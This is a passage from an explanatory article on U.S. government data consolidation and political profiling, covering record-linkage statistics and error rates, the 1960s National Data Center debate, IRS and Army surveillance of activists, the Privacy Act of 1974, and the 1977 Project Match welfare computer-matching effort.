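# Government database consolidation and AI-enabled political profiling in the United States

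## How government records are linked and where errors come from

Government database consolidation means making records that separate agencies hold searchable together, either by copying them into one place or by connecting the systems that store them. U.S. officials have proposed it since the 1960s to improve statistics, catch fraud in benefit programs, strengthen security and check who may vote. Critics have argued for nearly as long that a joined file on everyone would let whoever controls it watch and punish people. The debate intensified again on March 20, 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which directs agencies to consolidate data and cites waste, fraud and abuse as the reason. Venzke (2025) responded for the American Civil Liberties Union a month later in *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, which acknowledges that sharing data among agencies can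 bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse and security breaches.

Political profiling, one of the misuses that critics fear, means sorting or scoring named people by their actual or inferred political views, affiliations or activity. American campaigns routinely do this with lists of registered voters. A government agency could add tax, benefit, immigration and health records, and could use language models, which are AI systems trained on text, for much of the reading and comparing. The accuracy of such a profile would depend on how reliably the agency could tell whether two records describe the same person.

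Record linkage is the task of bringing together records about the same person from different sources. The American statistician Halbert Dunn introduced the term in 1946, comparing the records of a person's life, from birth to death, to pages of a book scattered among many offices. A false match attaches a stranger's record to a person, while a missed match leaves out a record that belongs to them.

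### Who holds which records

| Records | Who holds them | Number that usually identifies the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, reports of wages and other income | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Social Security number or taxpayer number |
| Social Security applications, earnings, pensions, disability benefits | Social Security Administration | Social Security number |
| Medicare enrollment | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | Medicare number, with a Social Security number behind it |
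| Medicaid, food and cash assistance | State agencies, under federal programs | State case number, usually with a Social Security number |
| Visas, green cards, naturalization, border crossings, deportations | Agencies within Homeland Security | Alien Registration Number, passport or visa number |
| Passports | State Department | Passport number |
| Driver's licenses | State motor vehicle agencies | License number |
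| Voter registration | State and local election offices | State voter number, often with a license number or the last four digits of a Social Security number |

*Trump Wants to Merge Government Data*, a New York Times article (Badger and Frenkel, 2025), lists 314 things the federal government might know about a person, including their mother's maiden name, bank account number, student debt, disability status and wages. The list came from 23 data systems at eight agencies, according to the extract in beSpacific's *What the Government Knows About You in Official Data Sets*.

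No single file covers everybody. *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics* (Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close, 2023) combined 31 administrative sources to count the US population on April 1, 2020. IRS files covered 88% of the people counted, and Medicare covered 15%. The main file on naturalizations, green cards and refugees covered under 4% of everyone counted but 18% of noncitizens. A private file from Veteran Service Group of Illinois covered 41%, more than any government source outside the IRS. These shares partly reflect which data the researchers could get, since they had driver's license data from only five states and no voter registration file.

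The Social Security number (SSN) is the closest thing to a common key for linking government records. The government created it to track contributions to the pension program, but other agencies and private firms adopted it so widely that some regard it as a "quasi-universal personal identification number", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* (2014). It is poor proof of identity. The Congressional Research Service (2005) explains that the number identifies a record, and that the card was never meant to identify its bearer. From 1946 to 1972, the cards carried the words "NOT FOR IDENTIFICATION" because applicants did not have to prove who they were.

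Many people and records lack a Social Security number (SSN). The IRS issues an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) to people who owe tax but cannot get an SSN. Homeland Security gives noncitizens an Alien Registration Number. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Alien numbers of migrant children are often sequential* (2020) notes that this number also has nine digits. An immigrant who becomes a citizen may have had all three. The census form has no field for any of them. So anyone joining these files ends up comparing names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

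### Linking two records, step by step

The Census Bureau has documented its linkage system in unusual detail. It uses the system for statistics, since federal law bars the use of census data for enforcement. *The Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* (Wagner and Layne, 2014) describes how the software gives each incoming record an anonymous key that stands for one person. The software finds the right key by searching reference files that the Bureau derives from the Numident, the Social Security Administration's master file of everyone issued an SSN, and from addresses in other federal files.

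Linking begins with cleaning, in which software splits names and addresses into parts and standardizes them, so that "Street" and "STR" both become "ST" and Bob becomes Robert. The software uses a separate table to blank out entries such as "Baby Girl". Wagner and Layne give the example of two records, one for a Mr. Bob G. Smith, Jr. at 2345 S. Main Street and one for a Robert George Smith at 2345 Main St. After cleaning, the first names agree, but the first record has only a middle initial where the second has a full middle name, and only the first includes "Junior" and "South". If a rule requires the first two letters of the middle name to agree, the software rejects the pair. A human reader might well accept it, but the records could belong to a father and son, because a Junior usually has the same name as his father.

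Next, the software selects which records to compare. Comparing every record in a file of 300 million with every record in a reference file of 1.2 billion would take 360 quadrillion comparisons, according to *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas, 2014). Linkage systems therefore use blocking, which means they compare only records that already agree on something, such as a ZIP code. As a result, they miss true matches that fall in different blocks. To miss fewer, the Census Bureau makes several passes, each looser than the one before. For a Seymour Henderson born on March 9, 1956, the strictest name search requires the exact birth date and names that sound alike. The loosest requires a first name starting with "Se", a last name starting with "He", and a birth date in March 1956.

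Within each block, the software compares the remaining fields, scores every pair of records, and accepts pairs that score at or above a threshold. Unmatched records go on to the next pass. Analysts inspect samples of the links, especially low-scoring ones from the loosest pass, to see whether the settings make sense.

A cruder method skips the scoring and counts how many identifiers agree. According to the Statistical Society of Canada, a single miscoded value can then prevent a link that all the other evidence supports, or create a false one, and the method cannot choose between two candidates who agree on the same number of identifiers. Agreement on a birth date should count for more than agreement on sex, but how much more has to be determined.

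### The Fellegi-Sunter model

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's national statistics bureau, worked out the standard answer in 1969. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, attach two probabilities to every field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because clerks mistype and people change their names. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. When a field agrees, it adds this weight to the pair's score:

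weight = log₂(*m*/*u*)

When the records disagree on a field, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records describe the same person.

The model has an upper and a lower cut-off. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and pairs in between are "possible links" for a clerk to examine. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any given rates of false and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided, which mattered to them because clerks are expensive. In production, the Census Bureau uses a single, deliberately high threshold with no middle band. Outside evaluators criticized this choice in 2011; Wagner and Layne reply that it performs extremely well in testing. No formula determines where a threshold should go, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), a review of the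 field, calls the choice a subjective process.

To see what the scores mean, suppose an official is searching 10 million records for one person, and exactly one record belongs to that person. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible.

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/25,000 | 24,250 | 14.6 |
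| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.6 |

Suppose an official searches a database of 10 million people for one person and finds a record with the right surname and birth date. The chance that it belongs to the right person is about 70%. Before the comparison, the odds for any one record are 1 to 10 million, and the two agreements multiply them by about 23 million, giving odds of about 2.3 to 1. The doubt remains because strangers can match by chance. About 10,000 people in the database share the surname, and one in 25,000 of those also shares the birth date, so the official should expect 0.4 strangers who match on both. If the first name also agrees, the expected number of strangers falls to 0.004 and the probability of a correct match rises above 99%.

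The score does not account for the length of the list. An official who finds a matching surname and birth date in a town's records can be nearly certain of the match, but the same agreement in a national file may be a coincidence, as states have found when comparing voter rolls. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), another review, suggests reading the model's output as the probability of a match, which requires the user to include the starting odds. The rarity of the name also matters, and Fellegi and Sunter give rarer names a larger weight. If one person in 100 has the surname, instead of one in 1,000, agreement on surname and birth date gives only a 19% chance that the records belong to the same person.

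Adding up the weights is legitimate only if the fields are independent both among true matches and among non-matches. For two different people, agreement on surname must not change the likelihood that their addresses agree. Families violate this assumption because people who share an address are often relatives with the same surname. Suppose half of all pairs of different people at the same address share a surname. Once the address has agreed, the true *u* for surname is 0.5 and its weight is 0.9, but a system that assumes independence still adds 9.9, overstating the odds of a match by a factor of 500. Twins also share a birth date, so only the first name separates them, and a father and son with the same name differ only in birth date and perhaps a "Jr." First names follow fashion, so two strangers of the same age are more likely than average to share one. Errors can also occur together,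 as when someone marries and changes surname and address in the same month.

Fellegi and Sunter knew the assumption was a simplification, but they believed linkage was "quite robust" against departures from it as long as the files contain enough identifying information. Their defense is reasonable for files with an SSN or a full address, and weakest for files with little besides names and birth dates. Later statisticians have built models that allow fields to depend on each other.

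### How often links go wrong

Wagner and Layne report the share of records to which the Census system assigned a key. It was 99.9% in an unnamed federal file from 2011, where nearly all records had SSNs; 90% in the 2010 census, which had no SSNs; and an average of 72% in two commercial files. These rates include any false matches and don't measure how many there were.

Layne and colleagues tested the searches on records in which a Social Security number had already confirmed the person's identity. They removed the number, ran the records through each search, and checked whether the software returned the same person.

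| Share of links to the wrong person | Medicare, 2011 | Indian Health Service, 2011 | Commercial data, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by address, name and birth date | 0.005% | 0.050% | 0.185% |
| Search by name and birth date | 0.26% | 0.71% | 4.18% |
| Search that allows for swapped names and partial dates | 0.18% | 0.39% | 6.60% |

The system is very accurate when it has a good address. Without one, the error rate is about 8 to just over 50 times as high, depending on the file and the search, and even 0.26% of the Medicare links comes to 129,480 people. Layne and colleagues reasonably call the high commercial figures deceptive, because few records reach those searches in normal use and one vendor's file had no day of birth. But the test was also biased toward low error rates, since it included only records with a verified SSN, and these are probably cleaner than the ones that need searching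 for.

Few agencies could repeat the exercise, because it requires records whose true owners are known. Layne and colleagues also tried a statistical model that predicts the false match rate from the scores. For the name search, it predicted 2.2% in the Medicare file, more than eight times the real rate, and 0.27% in the Indian Health Service file, well under half the real rate. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), a Census Bureau paper, argues that estimating error rates in general is "likely impossible" without known examples to train on. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) proposes a method that uses synthetic data. For now, an agency that joins two lists by name and birth date usually has only a rough idea of how many of its links are false.

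Missed matches are more common in some groups than in others. *Statistical Assessment of Record Linkage in the Estimation of the Citizen Voting-Age Population* (Brown, 2023) found higher linkage rates and more reliable links among white, non-Hispanic and older people. Linkage rates were also higher for citizens and people in richer neighborhoods. Brown relates the pattern to these groups moving house less often, because a reliable link depends on the address when there is no SSN. In the 2020 population count, Brown and colleagues could connect 82% of citizens to a person in that year's census, but only 41% of noncitizens. Some of that gap comes from people the census never reached, rather than from failed linkage.

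This unevenness distorts later analysis. *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026) shows that average earnings are overstated when researchers keep only the survey respondents who could be linked. Reweighting the sample helps, but Raze, Perales and Landivar (2024), in an earlier stage of that work, found that a basic version made the bias worse for Hispanic workers. Better training data may help more. In *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021) trained a linkage program on records matched by fingerprint, and accuracy improved most for women and minorities.

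### Wrong person, old fact, wrong inference

A false match puts a fact about one person into another person's file. Better linkage fixes this kind of error, but two other kinds remain even when every record is linked to the right person.

A record may be linked to the right person but be out of date. In late 2014 the Social Security Administration stopped sending the Census Bureau many of its new death records, and the problem lasted until 2018. The National Science Foundation warns in its data catalog that the copies from 2015 to 2018 significantly under-report deaths. Anyone who linked a list to those copies would have found many dead people who appeared to be alive, even if every link was correct. Citizenship records can also be out of date. Brown and colleagues had to use naturalization certificates to identify 7.8 million people as citizens because the Numident did not show their citizenship.

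A record can also be correct and current and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Many people with an ITIN are in the country unlawfully, but some have legal status, for instance as the dependent of someone with a work visa. An official who took the number as proof of unlawful presence would be wrong about them. For that reason, Brown and colleagues put the 6.7 million people they found with an ITIN and no other immigration information under "unknown legal status". Better matching or updating would not have settled these people's status, because the file does not contain that information.

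All of these errors carry over into a political profile. A false match puts a stranger's campaign donation or protest arrest in someone's file, and every later search that uses the same key returns it. A missed match leaves a gap that an official may treat as a fact. For example, a voter with no entry in a citizenship file looks like a noncitizen. Old data still list a person under a party they left years ago, or show a charge that a prosecutor dropped. Wrong inferences are probably the hardest errors to remove, because political acts are ambiguous. A person on a rally's attendance list may be a supporter, a reporter or an opponent. In states where only party members can vote in a primary, some people register with the party whose primary matters locally, whether or not they support it.

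Errors also accumulate. If a profile draws on ten files, and each link independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten links are correct is about 90%.

### Rare traits and accurate profiles

Even a profile with few errors can flag mostly the wrong people if the trait it looks for is rare. The base rate is the share of all people searched who have the trait. The precision of the search is the share of flagged people who have it.

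If 100 people on a list of 1 million have planned political violence, a program that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 of the planners and about 1,000 other people. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 flags would be correct. Even a tenfold cut in false flags would raise that share to only about 50%.

The same program's flags would be far more reliable for a common trait. If half the people on the list leaned toward one party, and the program detected that equally well, more than 99.8% of its flags would be right. The base-rate objection is therefore strong against searches for terrorists or fraudulent voters, but has little force against sorting a population by party.

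More accurate matching is good when the purpose is legitimate, because fewer people lose a benefit over a namesake's income and investigators waste less time. When the purpose is to punish opponents, accuracy makes things worse for the people it identifies. Suppose the 100 people had organized lawful protests and an agency wanted to single them out for tax audits. With the crude list, it would have to audit 1,100 people to reach 99 of them, at great expense, and the other 1,000 or so would complain and draw attention to the scheme. With a precise list, it could audit the 99 quietly. Those protesters would also have less to contest, because someone whose file contains a stranger's arrest can ask for a correction, but someone whose file is accurate can only object that the agency should not have compiled it.

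## The National Data Center proposal and the Privacy Act of 1974

The objection that agencies should not compile certain files at all, even accurate ones, became a national issue in 1966, when Congress held hearings on a proposed National Data Center. Economists had proposed the center as a research archive, but opponents feared it would lead to a file on every American, and the plan failed. Over the next few years, Congress learned that the Internal Revenue Service and the Army had been keeping files on activists. In 1974 it passed the Privacy Act, which is still the main federal law on how agencies handle records about people.

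### An archive for economists

By the early 1960s, economists had computers that could analyze very large files, but federal agencies held most of the files. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, uses the papers of the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that coordinated federal statistics, to reconstruct what happened next. The Social Science Research Council, a private body that supports academic research, set up a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles to study what data the agencies held. After three years, the committee reported in April 1965 that 20 statistical agencies had over 600 major data sets, stored on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for this data, but researchers often could not find out what existed. The committee wanted a federal center that would collect clean copies of the tapes, preserve the useful ones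 and run analyses for scholars, who would pay the cost and receive totals rather than individual records.

The Budget Bureau hired Edgar Dunn, of the research institute Resources for the Future, to work out how to do this. In his December 1965 report, Dunn shifted the emphasis from storing records to linking them, and called "record association" the "paramount need". For example, if one agency records who took a job-training course and another records what people earn, nobody can tell whether the course raised earnings without joining the two sets of records. The center he proposed would match records where necessary and, where the technology allowed, release only results that disclosed nothing about individuals.

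President Lyndon Johnson then announced a task force under Carl Kaysen of the Institute for Advanced Study, with Ruggles among its members. In October 1966 the task force recommended a center that would report, alongside the Census Bureau, to a new Director of the Federal Statistical System in the president's office. The center would keep an inventory of government data, enforce common confidentiality rules, and make federal, state and local files compatible. Kaysen's group argued that this would save money and reduce paperwork for people and businesses. The Budget Bureau's director had also told Johnson that a center would help plan the Great Society, the administration's social programs.

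None of the three reports specified exactly what the center would hold. Ruggles's committee had studied only machine-readable economic data, but Kaysen's proposal was broader. Kraus thinks the lack of detail let the public imagine what else the center might contain.

### Why a statistical file can become a dossier file

Two Democrats led the opposition. Senator Edward Long of Missouri questioned Dunn in June 1966, and Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held three days of hearings in July. Gallagher opened them by warning of the "future storage and regrouping of such personal information" (quoted in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, 2022).

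The main objection was that the center could regroup its records by person. To join a person's tax record to their census answers, it would need a name or number that identified the same person in both. As long as it kept that identifier, a clerk who could request the average income of veterans in Ohio could also request everything on one veteran. The center could destroy the identifiers after each match, but then it could not add the next year's records to the same people, and much of the value of linked data comes from following people over time. Anonymous keys like the ones the Census Bureau now uses reduce the risk, but someone must still be able to assign the right key to each new record.

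Dunn answered that a statistical system produces aggregates while an intelligence system produces information about individuals, and that officials would be less tempted to pervert the first into the second than people supposed. His distinction describes how the planners meant to use the file, but the file itself could serve either purpose. At the July hearings, according to Kraus, supporters could not explain how their center differed from a system for compiling dossiers.

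Gallagher accepted that the planners had no such aim. The worry was "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", as officials pressed to add tax, credit, health, school and police records. Gallagher also listed more immediate dangers: errors in the data, distortions from faulty machines, misuse by staff or by outsiders with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. The *Wall Street Journal* added that some agencies already harassed individuals and businesses, so the danger did not depend on a future tyrant. Canon Michael Hamilton of Washington Cathedral considered the possibility that such a tyrant might take control of the files and dismantle the safeguards. He still concluded that the country should cautiously go ahead, because refusing would show too little faith in its political system.

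Some researchers thought the alarm was misplaced because the government already had the records. Long's subcommittee surveyed federal files and found more than three billion records on individuals, many of them irrelevant to any government need. T.J. Vander Noot of the Economic Council of Canada argued that a center would only concentrate the existing privacy problem without creating a new one. He understated the change, since an official who must write to a dozen agencies will look up fewer people than one who can query a single machine. Ruggles argued more convincingly that centralizing files can protect people where a careless agency has been misusing those files.

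Supporters also relied on the law and on the Census Bureau's record. Kaysen's group said Congress could write a general rule on disclosure, and Herman Miller, a senior Census official, said that no scandal had involved misuse of census records. Miller did not mention that in 1943, under a wartime law that suspended confidentiality, the Bureau had given the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Historians documented this only in 2007. The episode supports Hamilton's fear more than Miller's confidence, because Congress itself had lifted the protection.

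Dunn later called the report's thin treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight", explaining that its intended readers were government statisticians who took confidentiality for granted. In 1967 the Budget Bureau retreated, and its officials promised that the center would hold only summaries and samples, with no file covering everyone. This was a stronger safeguard than a legal promise, because an official looking up a particular person would probably find nothing. It also made research harder. If two agencies each draw an independent 1% sample, only one person in 10,000 appears in both, so the agencies would have to sample the same people deliberately, for example by choosing people whose Social Security numbers end in certain digits.

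### How the plan died

Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau's chief of statistics, began drafting a bill in late 1967 but admitted he did not know how to build the privacy safeguards into it. Nobody introduced the bill. In the spring of 1968 the Bureau told Gallagher that it would first prepare a concrete plan, which other work would delay. In August, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended that the government postpone any center until it had fully explored how to protect privacy. By 1970 the Budget Bureau's successor, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had stopped working on the idea.

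*Americans on File*, a 1968 newspaper report, gave Gallagher most of the credit for the stalemate, which came despite five favorable government reports in two years. Privacy politics probably decided the matter, but the plan had other weaknesses. The American Statistical Association supported it in principle but said Kaysen's group was going "too far, too fast". The Census Bureau warned in January 1967 that most government statistical records could not be matched, given their condition and the computers of the day, and that matching the rest would be very costly. The center that Congress stopped may therefore have been unable, at the time, to do what either side expected.

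Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, call the lack of a national data center surprising, given that the government was otherwise expanding surveillance and analysis. Even without the center, the Census Bureau continued to match files for its own statistics. It had already used tax and Social Security records to check the incomes people reported in 1950.

### Tax files on activists

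The Special Service Staff, a secret IRS unit, came closest to what Gallagher had feared, even without a national data center. The IRS created it in 1969 after members of Congress and the White House complained that the agency was neglecting activist groups. They said large groups and their leaders should obey the tax laws like anyone else. The IRS official who proposed the unit meant it only to gather information and refer possible tax violations to field offices.

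The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported that in practice the unit chose its targets by their politics. The FBI was the largest source of names. Staff members believed they had no authority to destroy an FBI report, so they opened a file on its subject and looked the subject up in the IRS master files. If the person had not filed a return, they asked a field office to investigate. Otherwise, they reviewed the return for a possible audit. They also planned to check an FBI list of 2,300 organizations labeled "Old Left", "New Left" and "Right Wing" against the master files for businesses and tax-exempt groups.

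The targets eventually included 8,000 individuals and 3,000 groups. The Church Committee learned at a 1975 hearing that the groups included the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Library Association, the Conservative Book Club and about 50 branches of the National Urban League. Some entries were mistakes. A Justice Department printout of at least 10,000 names mixed activists with prominent citizens who the department thought could help calm a riot. The IRS staff did not know this and opened files on both. In another case, the staff were interested in an activist's wife, but a revenue officer checked a different woman with the same name.

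Activism was a poor sign of tax evasion. The unit checked about 5,000 taxpayers and referred 225 cases to field offices. By June 1975 its work had produced somewhat more than $600,000 in additional tax, $501,000 of it from four cases. Its managers had counted on the field offices to reject weak referrals, but revenue officers often treated a request from headquarters as an order. One auditor thought the unit's information on the Meiklejohn Civil Liberties Library, which indexed legal materials for lawyers, was too weak to justify an audit. The auditor examined the library anyway and found nothing to threaten its tax exemption. Commissioner Donald Alexander abolished the unit in 1973, soon after taking office and learning that it existed.

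The Special Service Staff needed linked data, but only to check one agency's list against another's master file. Other political uses of tax records did not require matching files. The FBI requested the returns of people it was already watching, and the IRS did not require a specific reason. The FBI used some of those returns to try to trigger audits of targets of COINTELPRO, its covert program for disrupting political groups. In 1961, after President John F. Kennedy publicly criticized right-wing extremists, an IRS lawyer listed 18 organizations for audit, taking some of the names from *Time* and *Newsweek*. The IRS then added left-wing groups, partly to avoid appearing to target one ideology.

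### Army files on civilians

The Army had a stronger reason to collect some information, since presidents could send it to put down riots. After the 1967 riots in Newark and Detroit, it prepared in case it had to send 10,000 troops to each of 25 cities at once. But it collected far more than it needed for this, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), a staff study of the Army's own printouts and publications. The staff estimated that the Army had reasonably current files on the politics of at least 100,000 civilians with no connection to the armed forces. The Church Committee later gave a similar figure and added that the Army had files on about as many domestic organizations.

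One set of volumes, which an editor called a blacklist, showed photographs and addresses of nearly 1,000 people. In one volume, 94 of the 237 entries described young Black people about whom the Army recorded only a single arrest in Alabama, either for parading without a permit or for what appeared to be a breach of a town ordinance. A separate two-volume reference work profiled 345 "personalities of interest". Its compilers in effect built linked dossiers by hand, relying mainly on the FBI but also using police, draft board, military medical and credit records. Some entries included psychiatric diagnoses.

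Most of the surveillance relied on agents who watched demonstrations, infiltrated groups and clipped newspapers, not on linked data. Army units built separate files with little coordination. When Senate staff checked 100 well-known names from one Army computer's printout against another's, they found 22 matches. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, wrote that the officers had acted without malevolent intent and that the files had no practical value to commanders.

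Scattered files were also hard to get rid of. In February 1970 the Army ordered the blacklist volumes destroyed, but six months later it had destruction certificates for only 46% of them. One office microfilmed its copy before destroying it.

### The 1973 report and FEDNET

A ban on a central data bank would not have prevented what the IRS and the Army did, because the IRS needed only a list from the FBI and the Army mostly built its own files. Preventing a repeat required rules about what an agency may record, whom it may share records with, and whether it must tell the public that the files exist.

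An advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, under the computer scientist Willis Ware, supplied many of those rules in July 1973. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles:

- No organization may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how the organization uses it.
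- They must be able to prevent the use of information for a purpose other than the one for which they gave it, unless they consent.
- They must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- The organization must make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

The committee also opposed turning the Social Security number into a universal identifier. Of its five principles, consolidation most directly threatens the third. None of them forbids an agency to record someone's politics, and Congress filled that gap separately.

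In 1974 a dispute over a computer network showed that agencies could create a national data bank without moving their files into one building. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment and manages property for the government, had been planning the network, FEDNET, since 1972 to give agencies affordable computing. OMB and members of Congress objected. Vice President Gerald Ford said that privacy protection was not yet strong enough to prevent officials from using FEDNET "to probe into the lives of individuals". Like Dunn eight years earlier, the agency's officials said they were astonished.

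The Senate committee that reported the privacy bill that September wrote, in a passage Kraus quotes, that dividing power among separate departments promotes accountability, and that "formal or de facto national data banks" without legal guarantees would tend to defeat that purpose. The committee thus treated the separation of records, which Dunn had considered the system's greatest deficiency, as a safeguard in itself. Ford, by then president, signed the Privacy Act on December 31, 1974.

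### What the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act regulates the transfers that an agency would need to build a national data bank, but does not prohibit one. In 1988, Congress specified that its amendments on computer matching do not authorize such a bank. The Act covers federal agencies and protects US citizens and permanent residents. Most of its rules apply only to a system of records, meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier. A file that staff search only by date or place falls outside this definition, even if it contains many names.

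An agency must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, for every system of records. The notice describes whom the system covers, what kinds of records it holds, where they come from, how they are used and how people can request their own files. Under this rule, the Special Service Staff could not lawfully have kept its files secret. An agency may also keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or presidential order requires it to carry out.

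**Consent.** An agency may not disclose a record to any person or other agency without the written consent of the person it describes, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. These include disclosures to the Census Bureau for its surveys, to Congress, and under a court order. Under the law enforcement exception, the head of the requesting agency must specify in writing the part of the record wanted and the enforcement activity, which is much more than the FBI had needed to obtain tax returns.

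The Privacy Act's "need to know" exception lets officers and employees of the agency that keeps a record see it without the subject's consent if they need it to perform their duties. High rank or a security clearance is not enough. The exception applies only within the agency, but a whole department may count as one agency, so it can let a department's offices share a record without consent.

Under the Privacy Act's "routine use" exception, an agency may disclose records for a published purpose that is compatible with the one for which it collected them. It must announce a new routine use at least 30 days ahead and invite comments. This exception is the most useful to anyone consolidating data, because agencies write their own routine uses and no outside body has to approve them. How much it permits depends on how strictly courts read "compatible".

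The Privacy Act lets people see their records, ask for corrections and, if the agency refuses, add a statement of disagreement. Agencies must also keep an account of most disclosures. When an agency uses a record to make a decision about someone, the record must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. These rules would help the woman whom the IRS mistook for an activist's wife, if she learned of the file.

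Subsection (e)(7) of the Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping any record of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship, assembly or petition. Exceptions apply if a statute or the person expressly authorizes the record, or if it is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". This is the Act's most direct response to the Army files, because the ban covers even accurate records, such as a correct list of people at a lawful march.

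The law-enforcement exception is the weak point. Police sometimes need to record speech, such as threats, but an agency that regards a whole movement as a potential source of crime can claim that nearly anything about its members is pertinent. Federal appeals courts also disagree about when an agency may keep old records. The court in Washington held in 1996 that the FBI could keep a record that had been pertinent when it was collected, while the court in San Francisco held in 2019 that keeping the record must itself serve an authorized enforcement activity.

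**Penalties.** People can sue to see or correct a record, and can claim damages of at least $1,000 if an agency's intentional or willful violation harms them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that only people who prove actual damages qualify for the minimum, and in 2012 that emotional distress does not count as actual damages. A protester who discovers an unlawful file but has lost no money may therefore receive no damages. Officials who willfully disclose protected records, or who keep a system of records without public notice, commit a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000. The same penalty applies to anyone who obtains a record under false pretenses.

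The CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their systems from the Privacy Act's rules on access and accuracy, though not from subsection (e)(7). The Senate's bill would have created a permanent privacy commission with power to investigate agencies, but the final law created only a temporary study commission. Enforcement therefore depends largely on individuals finding out what an agency has done with their records.

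## Project Match and the 1988 law on computer matching

In 1977, less than three years after President Ford signed the Privacy Act, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) compared federal payrolls with state welfare rolls. The effort, called Project Match, aimed to catch federal employees who were improperly drawing Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash program for poor families. It was the first major federal use of computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records to find people who appear in both or whose details conflict. Project Match started a dispute that lasted until Congress regulated the technique in 1988.

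### From raw matches to indictments

HEW first tried the method on its own staff. *Time* reported that a pilot on the department's 6,000 Washington employees produced 216 raw matches, including 77 people who were ineligible for welfare and 39 who were receiving too much. A wider match in the District of Columbia then produced over 1,700 names. *Project Match* (Jacobson, 1977), a memo from the Civil Service Commission to federal personnel directors, warned that many of these people would turn out to be entitled to their benefits, since a parent with a low wage could still qualify. Officials were to review every name before disclosing it or taking any action.

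The HEW Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (1979) gives the national results as of March 15, 1979.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Civilian and military employee records compared | 4.8 million |
| Raw matches | over 33,000 |
| Cases left after removing low earners and former employees | about 18,900 |
| Cases that states had reviewed | 14,352 |
| Eligible and correctly paid | 9,607 |
| Overpaid | 3,066 |
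| Ineligible | 1,644 |
| Underpaid | 35 |
| Federal indictments | 52 |
| State and county criminal complaints | 22 |
| Pretrial diversions (agreements that avoid a trial) | 22 |

About a third of the reviewed cases involved an overpaid or ineligible family. If the same proportion held for the unreviewed cases, the total would be about 6,200, fewer than one in five of the raw matches.

Some of the other matches arose because the lists came from different dates. The welfare rolls were from August 1977 and the civilian payroll was from March, so someone who lost a federal job in the spring and went on welfare in the summer would appear on both. Only one in eight of the 3,502 military cases involved a wrong payment. The service member was usually not the main recipient; typically, a teenager in a family on welfare had enlisted, and the welfare office was slow to hear about it.

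An overpayment is not necessarily fraud, and HEW referred only the worst cases to federal prosecutors, those of employees who earned at least $10,000 and had improperly received more than $2,000. Investigators still had about 1,000 cases in March 1979, but HEW expected prosecutors to decline most of them.

HEW had identified $4.1 million that recipients might have to repay, but it did not know how much the authorities were trying to recover. It also estimated that reduced payments would save the federal government $7.9 million in the first year, against a federal cost of $2.2 million. The savings estimate included a companion search for people drawing welfare in two states, in which 1,284 of 7,772 reviewed cases proved to be real duplicates. Most of the claimed benefit was therefore a forecast of avoided payments, which assumed that these families would otherwise have stayed on the rolls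 at the same rate for a year.

### How the records moved under the Privacy Act

The Civil Service Commission's top lawyer doubted that Project Match qualified for the Privacy Act's routine-use exception, which requires a new use of records to be compatible with the original use. The lawyer argued that the commission had not collected personnel records to detect welfare abuse, and that nothing suggested any particular employee had broken the law.

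*Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows how officials got around these objections. The Defense Department declared the transfer of its military payroll a new routine use. The Civil Service Commission gave up its records, reasoning that HEW could have requested the same information under the Freedom of Information Act. State welfare agencies could send their rolls because the Privacy Act does not bind states. Another new routine use let officials send the matched welfare records to the agencies that employed the people listed in them, and existing routine uses covered referrals to prosecutors.

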